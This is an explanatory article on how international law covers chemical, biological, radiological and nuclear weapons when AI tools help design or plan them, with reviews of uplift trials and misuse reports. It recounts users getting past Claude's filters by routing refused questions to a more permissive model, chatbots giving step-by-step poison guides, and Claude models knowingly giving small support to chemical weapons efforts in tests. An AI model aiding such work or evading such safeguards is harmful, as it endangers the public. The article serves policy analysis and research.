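# Weapons of mass destruction, AI assistance and the law of armed conflict

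## What law governs weapons of mass destruction?

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The usual term in AI companies and safety policies is CBRN. A chemical weapon harms through the toxicity of a substance, a biological weapon through disease-causing organisms or toxins, and a nuclear weapon through an atomic explosion. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without an atomic explosion. States have spent a century writing rules against these weapons, and the rules differ considerably by type of weapon. AI systems can now explain, plan and help design scientific work, so lawyers and governments have begun to ask whether the rules still cover the ways someone might get such a weapon.

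The term "weapons of mass destruction" is older than most of the law on these weapons. The Global Governance Forum (2024), which calls that law a patchwork, recounts that the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in 1946, set up a commission to rid national armaments of atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Two years later a UN commission listed atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction, plus any future weapon of comparable effect. No treaty defines the term for all purposes. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, points out that even the Security Council's main resolution on the subject makes no operational use of the phrase and instead names nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

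If a private individual, working alone in a country at peace, asks an AI system for help making a chemical weapon, the law of armed conflict does not apply. That law, also called international humanitarian law, binds the parties to a war, and here there is no war. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a 1993 treaty, does apply, but it binds the state rather than the individual, and it requires the state to outlaw what the individual is trying to do. Any law the individual breaks is therefore a national criminal law, and whether the request itself is already an offence depends on how the country wrote that law.

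The legal position depends on who is involved and where. If the person is an officer in an army at war and intends to use the weapon, the law of armed conflict applies alongside the treaty. If the person works in a government weapons programme, the state itself is breaking the treaty, whether or not it is at war. If the AI company is in another country, that country's government also has duties.

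### Rules for war and rules for all times

The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), known as the Geneva Protocol, is the classic example of a weapons rule in the law of armed conflict. It bans the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare", but not making or stockpiling them. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes it as a contract in which the parties promised restraint only to one another, so a state could answer a gas attack in kind and had no obligations under the Protocol to an enemy that had not joined or to an insurgent group. Many governments spelled this out in reservations, though most have since withdrawn them. Most states and scholars now regard the ban as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the Protocol.

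Diplomats in the 1920s already faced the problem now called dual-use, which AI has made topical again. Many of the chemicals that armies had used as weapons also had ordinary commercial uses. Zanders quotes the French delegate René Viviani, who told a League of Nations committee in 1920 that nobody could prevent the use of poison gas without preventing its manufacture, and that this would be harder than with guns. The League's military advisers thought a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, made a proposal that few people who worry about AI and weapons would make now. He wanted scientists to publish all their research on war gases because he thought shared knowledge would make the weapons impracticable.

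Arms control law consists of the treaties and resolutions that ban or limit having, making or spreading weapons, activities the Protocol had left alone. It applies in peace as well as in war. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons, according to a background paper its support staff wrote for the United Nations (2025). The CWC followed two decades later. Parties to either treaty undertake "never under any circumstances" to do what it forbids. Zanders contrasts this with the Protocol's bargain, because one state's breach of either treaty does not release the others.

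The two bodies of law overlap somewhat. The CWC bans use as well as possession, so it also governs conduct in war. The operative ban in the BWC does not mention use. Barry de Vries, a legal researcher at Giessen, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) that the negotiators did not want to create a parallel to the Geneva Protocol. Later conferences of the parties agreed that the ban covers use anyway.

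The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons but does not ban their use. It accepts that the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) possess nuclear weapons, obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament, and commits its other parties not to acquire them. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that a review conference ended without agreement in May 2026, for the third time running, but the treaty's obligations remain in force.

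In 2017, states tired of waiting for disarmament adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons outright. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and none of the nine has joined.

These treaties all impose duties on states, leaving each government to deal with individuals and terrorist groups. In April 2004 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* required every state to refrain from giving any support to non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, states must also outlaw such attempts, along with helping or financing them, and keep controls over materials, borders and exports. The Council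 defined a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities that the resolution covers. That definition includes a person acting alone at a computer and, it seems, a private AI company whose staff knowingly joined in a weapons plot.

This second body of law matters more for AI. Anyone who wants such a weapon has to learn, plan, buy and build long before using it, and an AI system would help mostly in those stages. The weapon may also be built and used without any war. The religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, when Japan was at peace. Japan could prosecute the killings as murder, but it had no specific law against making or holding sarin until its parliament passed one the following month. The case shows how arms control law depends on national law to reach private people.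 A treaty or resolution obliges the state, the state passes a criminal law, and police and courts apply that law to people. If the state has not passed such a law, a private person may for some time be able to do what no government could lawfully do.

The main instruments compare as follows.

| Weapons | Instrument | What it bans | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Geneva Protocol (1925) | Use in war only | 146 states, on Zanders's count; custom extends the ban to the rest | No inspectors; the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use |
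| Chemical | CWC (1993) | Use, development, production, possession, transfer, and help to anyone | 193 states | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), through declarations and inspections |
| Biological | BWC (1972) | Development, production, possession, transfer, and help to anyone; use, by later agreement | 189 states, on the United Nations' count | Nobody; the Security Council can investigate complaints |
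| Radiological | No treaty of their own | No specific ban | No state | Nobody |
| Nuclear | NPT (1968) | Transfer by the five recognised nuclear powers, and their help to others; making or acquiring by all other parties | 191 states, on AP's count | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in the states without nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear | TPNW (2017) | Use, threats, testing, development, production, possession, transfer, and help to anyone | 75 states, on WPXI's count | No inspectors of its own; parties rely on the IAEA |
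| Chemical, biological and nuclear | Resolution 1540 (2004) | State support for non-state actors; states must outlaw the weapons for those actors too | All UN member states | A Security Council committee monitors; no inspections |

The instruments differ most in the last column. CWC parties declare their relevant chemicals and plants, and OPCW inspectors visit. *Chemical weapons and security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists 193 parties and reports that inspectors finished overseeing the destruction of every declared stockpile in 2023. A party that suspects another of cheating may demand a "challenge inspection", which the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes as "any time, anywhere" with no right of refusal. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

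The BWC has nothing comparable. Its permanent staff is a small unit, which the parties decided in 2022 to enlarge from three people to four. Parties are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. The most reports ever submitted was 113, for 2024. Some 75 parties sent nothing for that year, and no inspectors check whether the others reported truthfully. De Vries calls the lack of a real verification mechanism a major flaw, and few specialists would disagree.

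Even a strong inspectorate needs the host government to grant access. In May 2026, AP reported that Iran, an NPT party, had not let IAEA inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. A more basic limit is that inspectors visit state and industrial facilities based on what governments declare. A private person plotting at home with an AI system would never appear in a declaration, so under any treaty, finding that person is a job for national police and intelligence services.

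Few states remain outside the treaties, but several are outside more than one. Israel has signed the CWC without ratifying it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. For the BWC, the United Nations lists Egypt, Somalia and Syria as having signed but not ratified, and Israel and Djibouti as having neither signed nor joined. (SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190 parties, but in the UN's numbering Kiribati, which joined in May 2025, was the 189th.) India, Pakistan and Israel remain outside the NPT, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Resolution 1540 binds all of these states. For an AI user in a country that has joined none of the disarmament treaties, it may be the only international rule that requires the local government to have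 a law on these weapons.

No treaty specifically bans radiological weapons. The UN General Assembly has called for a ban since 1969, according to the past resolutions listed in its *Radiological weapons* (2023). The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a joint draft treaty in 1979, but the talks failed. The 2023 resolution calls on states not to use such weapons, but General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Security Council Resolution 1540 does not cover radiological weapons either, because it names only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism does require its parties to punish individuals who possess radioactive material, or a device that spreads it, with intent to kill or injure. The law therefore treats the four CBRN categories less uniformly than an AI safety policy that groups them together.

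### The AI tools at issue

"AI" covers several different technologies. *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for diplomats based on a year of expert surveys and workshops, urges policymakers to ask about particular tools, their training data and their purposes instead of discussing the impact of AI in general. It distinguishes generative systems, which learn from vast amounts of internet text and will attempt almost any task, from predictive systems, which learn from curated data to do one job well.

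Four kinds of tool come up in the debate. General chatbots generate explanations and advice. Biological design tools are trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the chair of the BWC's working group on strengthening the treaty drew delegates' attention in August 2026 to reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Chemical synthesis planners propose a series of reactions that should produce a given molecule, a routine task in drug discovery. AI agents pursue a goal over many steps and operate other software as they go. Some can send instructions to a remotely operated or "cloud" laboratory, where robots carry out the experiment.

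Using AI makes little difference to the bans themselves, since under the BWC and the CWC the legality of a biological or chemical agent depends on the purpose for which somebody holds it (the general-purpose criterion). It matters more for establishing who did what. A chatbot provides information that a person still has to act on, whereas an AI agent that runs a cloud laboratory could take part in producing the substance, which is much closer to the acts that the treaties prohibit. De Vries warns that such laboratories create problems of jurisdiction and oversight. The user may be in one country, the AI company in a second and the robots in a third. The BWC obliges each of those states, if it is a party, to prevent the making of biological weapons on its own territory, but each state's regulator may see only a fragment of the work.

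## How much do AI tools help someone make such a weapon?

AI could help weapon makers by giving novices easier access to existing knowledge, letting trained scientists work faster, or making it possible to design new agents. The evidence for these effects is uneven. Researchers have run controlled trials with novices, nearly all in biology. For trained scientists, the evidence is mostly case reports and testimonials. For new agents, it is computer predictions, and the best-known demonstration stopped before making any agents.

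Specialists call the benefit "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources available to them. They usually compare the AI system with a search engine, because much of the relevant science has been publicly available for decades.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The group gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading chatbots from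 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Staff told participants the goal of each task but taught them no techniques, so they had to work out the method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The chatbot group did slightly better on other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through almost every procedure, even where they did not finish. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean chatbots made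 success less likely, to 2.62.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concedes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. The team later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a modest one. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real weapon maker would have to do.

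Over the weeks, participants with chatbots grew less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while those without them grew more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource. This fits an old explanation that biological weapons are hard to make because the work requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it.

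A later study of the same trial complicates that explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), done for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND, analysed the chatbot transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on choosing which pieces of DNA to combine and by which method, a step that needed no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

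Twelve out of 29 is 41%, whereas 12 out of 56 is 21%. The higher figure probably overstates the participants' hand skills, since those who got the computer work right may have been more capable all round. But some of what had looked like clumsiness at the bench was bad advice from the chatbots. That is less reassuring, because developers can fix bad advice much faster than novices can acquire hand skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. Only another trial could show how many more novices would now finish, but the 2025 figures are a poor guide to current models. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using them as a worst case.

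### Plans and test scores

The first uplift studies, in 2024, tested plans and answers instead of laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises the two best known. OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating a biological threat and found that its GPT-4 model gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain over using the internet alone. RAND had teams play the attackers and found no significant difference in viability between plans made with and without a chatbot. For a while these results supported the view that chatbots added little to a search engine.

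On the Virology Capabilities Test, a computer-based test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model in the test developers' own study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions within their own fields scored 22.1%. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on such questions in early 2025. METR worked on the Active Site trial because nobody knew whether those scores meant that the models could help a novice do laboratory work.

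*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices working at computers, found a much larger effect than the laboratory trial did. It covered eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Scale Labs, the research arm of an AI data company and a partner in the study, says the novices with AI also beat trained experts on several of the tests.

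*Novice Uplift?*, a commentator's critique of the study, puts the raw accuracies at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were wrong even with AI. The ratio of those figures is about 3.4, so the headline multiple presumably comes from a statistical adjustment. Beating the experts is also less impressive than it sounds, if the virologists' 22.1% is any guide to how hard such questions are. Even so, the contrast with the laboratory trial is too large to dismiss. AI helps novices a good deal with the on-screen part of the work and less with the hands-on part.

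Specialists who test chatbots tend to be more alarmed than these figures seem to warrant. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how a chatbot gave a plan for a massacre to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test it before its release. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the companies replied that such answers do not contain enough information to cause real harm. Relman and the companies may both be right, since an expert knows which questions to ask and can tell a sound answer from one that only sounds plausible. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices can do neither.

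### Trained scientists and new agents

If chatbots are more useful to people who can judge their answers, trained people should gain more from them than novices. The 2026 review suggests this is true of users with basic university training in biology. Direct evidence about experts comes mainly from ordinary science. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed researchers to whom Anthropic had given early access to its research assistant. Stephen Francis, who studies brain cancer at the University of California, San Francisco, said that the assistant often listed his own top three ideas for the next analysis and added a couple more. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle could assemble literature reviews far faster than before, but had to check them for mistakes.

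These are testimonials from people the company chose, and neither scientist measured the time saved. But reading the literature, planning experiments and analysing data are the same jobs whether a laboratory is making a vaccine or a weapon, so the saving would probably carry over. Automation may also take over some of the hand work. The 2026 review describes BioMARS, a system in which AI agents write a procedure, translate it into instructions for a two-armed robot, and grow cells about as well as people do by hand.

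The standard demonstration that AI could design new agents is *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used a model that proposed candidate drugs and normally penalised those it predicted to be toxic. For a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological threats, they changed it to favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents that had not been in its training data, which gives some reason to take its other predictions seriously. Many of the rest were new, and the model rated some of them as more toxic than known warfare agents.

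The team did not make or test any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would have worked. An attacker would still have to make a molecule, keep it stable and deliver it. Attackers also have little need for new agents, because existing ones are already lethal. New agents would mostly interest a state or a well-equipped group that wanted to evade detection or defences.

Chatbots and design tools are now merging. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body, warns that general AI agents may become able to use published literature and open software to approximate what restricted biological tools do. They might also help users restore abilities that developers had removed from a tool. The Forum presents both as possible developments, not observed ones. Of AI's effects on weapon-making, the design of new agents has the least evidence of misuse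 but perhaps the most room to grow, given these possibilities and the AI-designed viruses that delegates to the BWC's working group heard about in August 2026.

### What users have asked for

Trials show what people could do with AI, but not whether anyone is trying to use it to make a weapon. Until 2026 there was almost no public evidence on that question.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons since the summer of 2025. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) states that the Journal's sources included current and former employees of the AI companies, and that OpenAI told the Journal most of the questions were about poisons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that some users received step-by-step guides that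 employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. One user who had asked about ricin, a toxin from castor beans, also said something about killing their parents. OpenAI closed the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and no US federal law required it to.

It is unclear how many of these people intended to make a weapon. Pearl read the Journal's account as strongly implying real use. *ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of the same report, says that people familiar with the exchanges could not say whether the requests came from real attempts or from people testing the systems. The requests also went to rival chatbots. The hundreds of people involved are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and some were presumably asking out of curiosity or morbid interest, or for a thriller they were writing. The Journal's report establishes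 that people ask and that the chatbot sometimes answered, but it contains no case of anyone making a weapon from the answers.

Google disclosed a similar request in September 2026. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes Google as saying that someone had tried to get a complete technical guide to biological weapons from its Gemini model.

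The alleged ricin plot in India comes closest to a case in which a suspect did more than ask questions. Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor, Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin, and two other men in November 2025. In May 2026 the National Investigation Agency charged them with planning mass poisonings for the Islamic State group, according to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*. The agency alleges that Mohiuddin had turned his home into a secret laboratory. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court has yet tested the allegations.

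AI played a small part, if any, in the ricin plot in India. Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), which draws on press reports, says that the doctor used search engines and ChatGPT for research and followed detailed instructions from a handler abroad. The Hindustan Times account of the charges does not mention AI. The case is poor evidence of what a chatbot adds because the doctor had a human instructor. The plot failed because police stopped a car at a toll plaza.

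The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which draws on the company's own records to describe five cases in which working scientists used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The users, several of whom had links to state research programmes, had evaded the company's ban on users in their countries.

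- A platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists sent Claude a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Civilian researchers had written it, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Claude's filters blocked the request. The platform's developers then arranged for a more permissive model from another company to answer the questions that Claude refused.
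- A researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical.
- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It concerned how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system, and the filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
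- A state-supported researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for optimising molecules based on them. The stated goal was new medicines, including painkillers, but some of the targets were ones that cause paralysis.
- A researcher on a national programme redesigned toxins by computer and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm, and it admits that it cannot reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical fields. Research that shows how a virus becomes dangerous is useful to both vaccine designers and weapon makers. The company notes that the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme employed thousands of scientists who believed their work was basic or defensive, so even an honest researcher might not know that their work serves a weapons programme. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic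 Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that the company found no concrete instance of an outright nefarious purpose.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity by what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because it withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, outsiders cannot check its judgement. The cases are good evidence that state-linked laboratories use disguised accounts to get access to these models, but they are not evidence of a weapons programme.

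### Who gains most

Many biosecurity specialists hold that information was never the main obstacle. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from mentors at the bench, and that AI models cannot learn them from text. The history of attacks by non-state groups broadly supports this. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the perpetrators produced only crude preparations. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

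Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London and one of Urbina's co-authors, thinks the larger danger is the help that AI gives to institutions that already have experts. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, makes a similar argument in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). He says that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons and that AI companies should deny those countries' researchers access to the most capable models.

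The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If a lack of skill, materials and delivery holds people back, AI should help most where those things are already in place, in state laboratories and perhaps a few companies and universities. The sceptics' best argument about novices is therefore a reason to worry about institutions. But a well-staffed weapons programme needs AI less than anyone, because it can put its own experts on the problem. Anthropic's bird flu case, where weak models gave mostly clerical help, fits this objection better than the hour-long grant application, which a stronger model wrote.

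The claim about novices is also uncertain. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on mentoring. Some tacit knowledge is apparently easier to pick up than specialists had assumed, and even a low success rate among novices could produce one dangerous person. The institutional worry is stronger on present evidence, though better models and robots could change that within a few years.

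How much AI helps, and whom, affects which law matters. If AI mainly speeds up state laboratories, prevention depends less on national police than on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has no inspectors.

### The developers' own assessments

AI companies test their models for CBRN risks before release and use the results to help decide on safeguards. They generally test whether a model could help a person with little training make a known weapon, and whether it could help experts make something worse.

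Anthropic has become less confident that its models can't help someone make such a weapon. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter protections against CBRN misuse as a precaution, because test results had improved to the point where it could no longer rule out the danger. It still judged its models to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Its September 2026 report withdraws that assurance for current models, and the company restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic is saying that it can't rule out uplift, which is a weaker claim than having measured it.

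OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that in the summer of 2025 the company internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, although employees were still finding problematic answers.

Reflection, a smaller AI developer, describes a trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Ten used the company's new Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese competitor. Reflection scored the plans against 14 indicators and concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

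That conclusion is stronger than the design allows. No group worked without AI, so the trial could compare the two models but could hardly show how much either adds to what a search engine provides. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small, that an outlier distorted the results, and that the trial included no laboratory work. It says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

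### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Chemical weapons have received far less study than biological ones, even though most of the worrying questions put to ChatGPT concerned poisons. Urbina's experiment concerned design, and the trials of novices tested biology. What developers have published on chemical weapons is partly about whether a model is willing to help, rather than how useful its help is. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that in some tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer, the models knowingly gave small amounts of support to chemical weapons efforts. Nobody has shown publicly whether a novice with a current chatbot would get further with a chemical agent than one with a search engine. The results from biology may not transfer, because chemistry involves different skills and hazards.

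There is almost no public evidence on how much AI helps someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. States guard these materials, and IAEA inspectors account for them in many countries. AI might save time for a state that already has the material and the engineers, but governments classify much of the knowledge needed to judge such help and would probably classify the test results too. The main obstacle to making a radiological weapon is obtaining radioactive material. Knowledge matters less, so AI can help less. This is an inference from how the weapons work, and no published trial has tested it.

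## Are weapons designed with AI covered by the existing bans?

The bans on chemical and biological weapons cover weapons designed with AI. The treaties, negotiated decades ago, define these weapons by the purpose for which someone holds them, regardless of how that person found or made them. AI poses more of a problem for the measures used to implement the bans, which rely on lists of known agents and evidence of intent. Nuclear and radiological weapons fall under different kinds of rules, but the method of design matters little there either.

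### A ban defined by purpose

Each party to the BWC undertakes in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if the type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This is the general-purpose criterion. The treaty has no list of forbidden diseases. A government may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but keeping the same bacteria to fill a bomb breaks the treaty.

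The Biological Weapons Convention's words about origin and method bring agents designed with AI under the ban. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that the ban extends to toxins that chemists synthesise as well as those that organisms produce. Using an AI model to propose a new protein is one more method. The parties removed most of the remaining doubt at their 2006 review conference, where they agreed that Article I covers artificially created or altered agents and their components, and that it applies to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields of science. The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints that wording, and according to *Science and technology*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the parties reaffirmed it in 2016. Computer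 science is surely a relevant field once people use it to design organisms.

Article II of the CWC leads to the same result with a different definition. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, again whatever its origin or method of production. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) count as chemical weapons by default, unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose.

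Lalitha Sundaram, who studies biological risk at Cambridge, concludes that the use of AI is "immaterial" to either treaty. The texts are hard to read any other way.

It is less clear when a breach begins. AI design work produces a file describing a molecule or a genome, and the file itself is neither a toxic chemical nor a microbe. Both treaties ban developing a weapon as well as making one, so a breach can start before any agent exists. But neither bans research as such, and lawyers have long argued over where research ends and development begins. Purpose has to settle that question here too. Somebody who uses a model to search for a nerve agent in order to kill people is developing a weapon, but Fabio Urbina's team was not doing so when it ran such a search to warn a conference of the danger.

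### A new molecule on no list

Suppose a chemist uses a generative model to design X, a toxic molecule that nobody has described before. Whether making X is lawful depends on its purpose. A drug company may make a little because it might lead to a painkiller, and a defence laboratory may make some to test whether its gas masks stop it. If a country's army fills shells with X, the country has made chemical weapons. A cult that makes X to release in a railway station has also made a chemical weapon, and the CWC requires the state to have a law against this.

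However, X is not on any of the CWC's three schedules of named chemicals, so making it does not trigger the kind of routine declaration or inspection that a scheduled chemical does. Companies and laboratories that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts report them through their governments. *Fundamental Provisions*, from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, explains that the drafters chose the chemicals for their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness. X is unscheduled because it has never been used in war and has no commercial use.

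A factory making X on an industrial scale might still have to be declared and inspected, because the treaty also provides for checks on plants that produce unscheduled organic chemicals. But the declaration describes the plant and its overall output, not every molecule it makes. The treaty also requires states to declare any chemical weapons they own, including shells filled with X, but a state that had made them secretly would be unlikely to do so.

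The schedules list chemicals identified "for the application of verification measures", according to a bracketed sentence in Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They determine which chemicals inspectors routinely check, not what the treaty bans. AI could help design toxic chemicals that are missing from the schedules, but that would not change the ban.

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a working group of 15 experts, warns that thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents might be about as lethal as those agents yet fall outside current controls. AI synthesis planners might also find ways to make known agents from unscheduled precursors, which would leave "blind spots" in verification. The ban still covers those precursors if somebody holds them to make a weapon, but nobody would be monitoring them. The group recommends that the OPCW use the same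 kinds of tool to map the gaps before others exploit them. This seems sensible, although a catalogue of unmonitored lethal chemicals would be dangerous, and the OPCW would have to be careful about who saw it.

Something close to the case of X has already happened, without AI. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. No schedule listed the Novichok agents at the time, but that gave nobody a defence, because a toxic chemical that someone uses to kill is a chemical weapon under Article II. The lists took much longer to catch up. The CWC's parties agreed to add the agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. (An opinion piece by Onzila Aziz, Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, gives the delay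 as almost 17 months, which is too short on these dates.)

Aziz fears that AI will generate new agents faster than the parties can list them, and she is probably right. But she goes too far when she calls such chemicals "beyond the scope" of the CWC. They are only outside its schedules, and she accepts later in the piece that using AI to pursue a prohibited goal would in principle breach Article I. Listing families of related chemicals, as the parties did for most of the Novichok entries, can narrow the gap but not close it, because an AI tool can propose thousands of candidates in an afternoon.

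The same weakness affects any national law that lists specific agents. A criminal statute that copies the schedules would not cover the cult's supply of X, but one that copies the general-purpose criterion would. The BWC has no schedules, but governments use lists of dangerous pathogens to decide which laboratories to supervise and which exports to license, and a newly designed organism might not be on any of them.

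### Permitted purposes

Both bans depend on purpose, and both treaties define the acceptable purposes broadly. The BWC permits prophylactic work (preventing disease), protective work such as testing masks and detectors, and any other peaceful work. The CWC permits industrial, agricultural, research and medical uses, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control.

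Law enforcement is probably the easiest of the Chemical Weapons Convention's permitted purposes to abuse. A government could use AI to design a powerful sedative and call it police equipment. In December 2021 the convention's parties voted that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement purposes, which rules out much of that argument.

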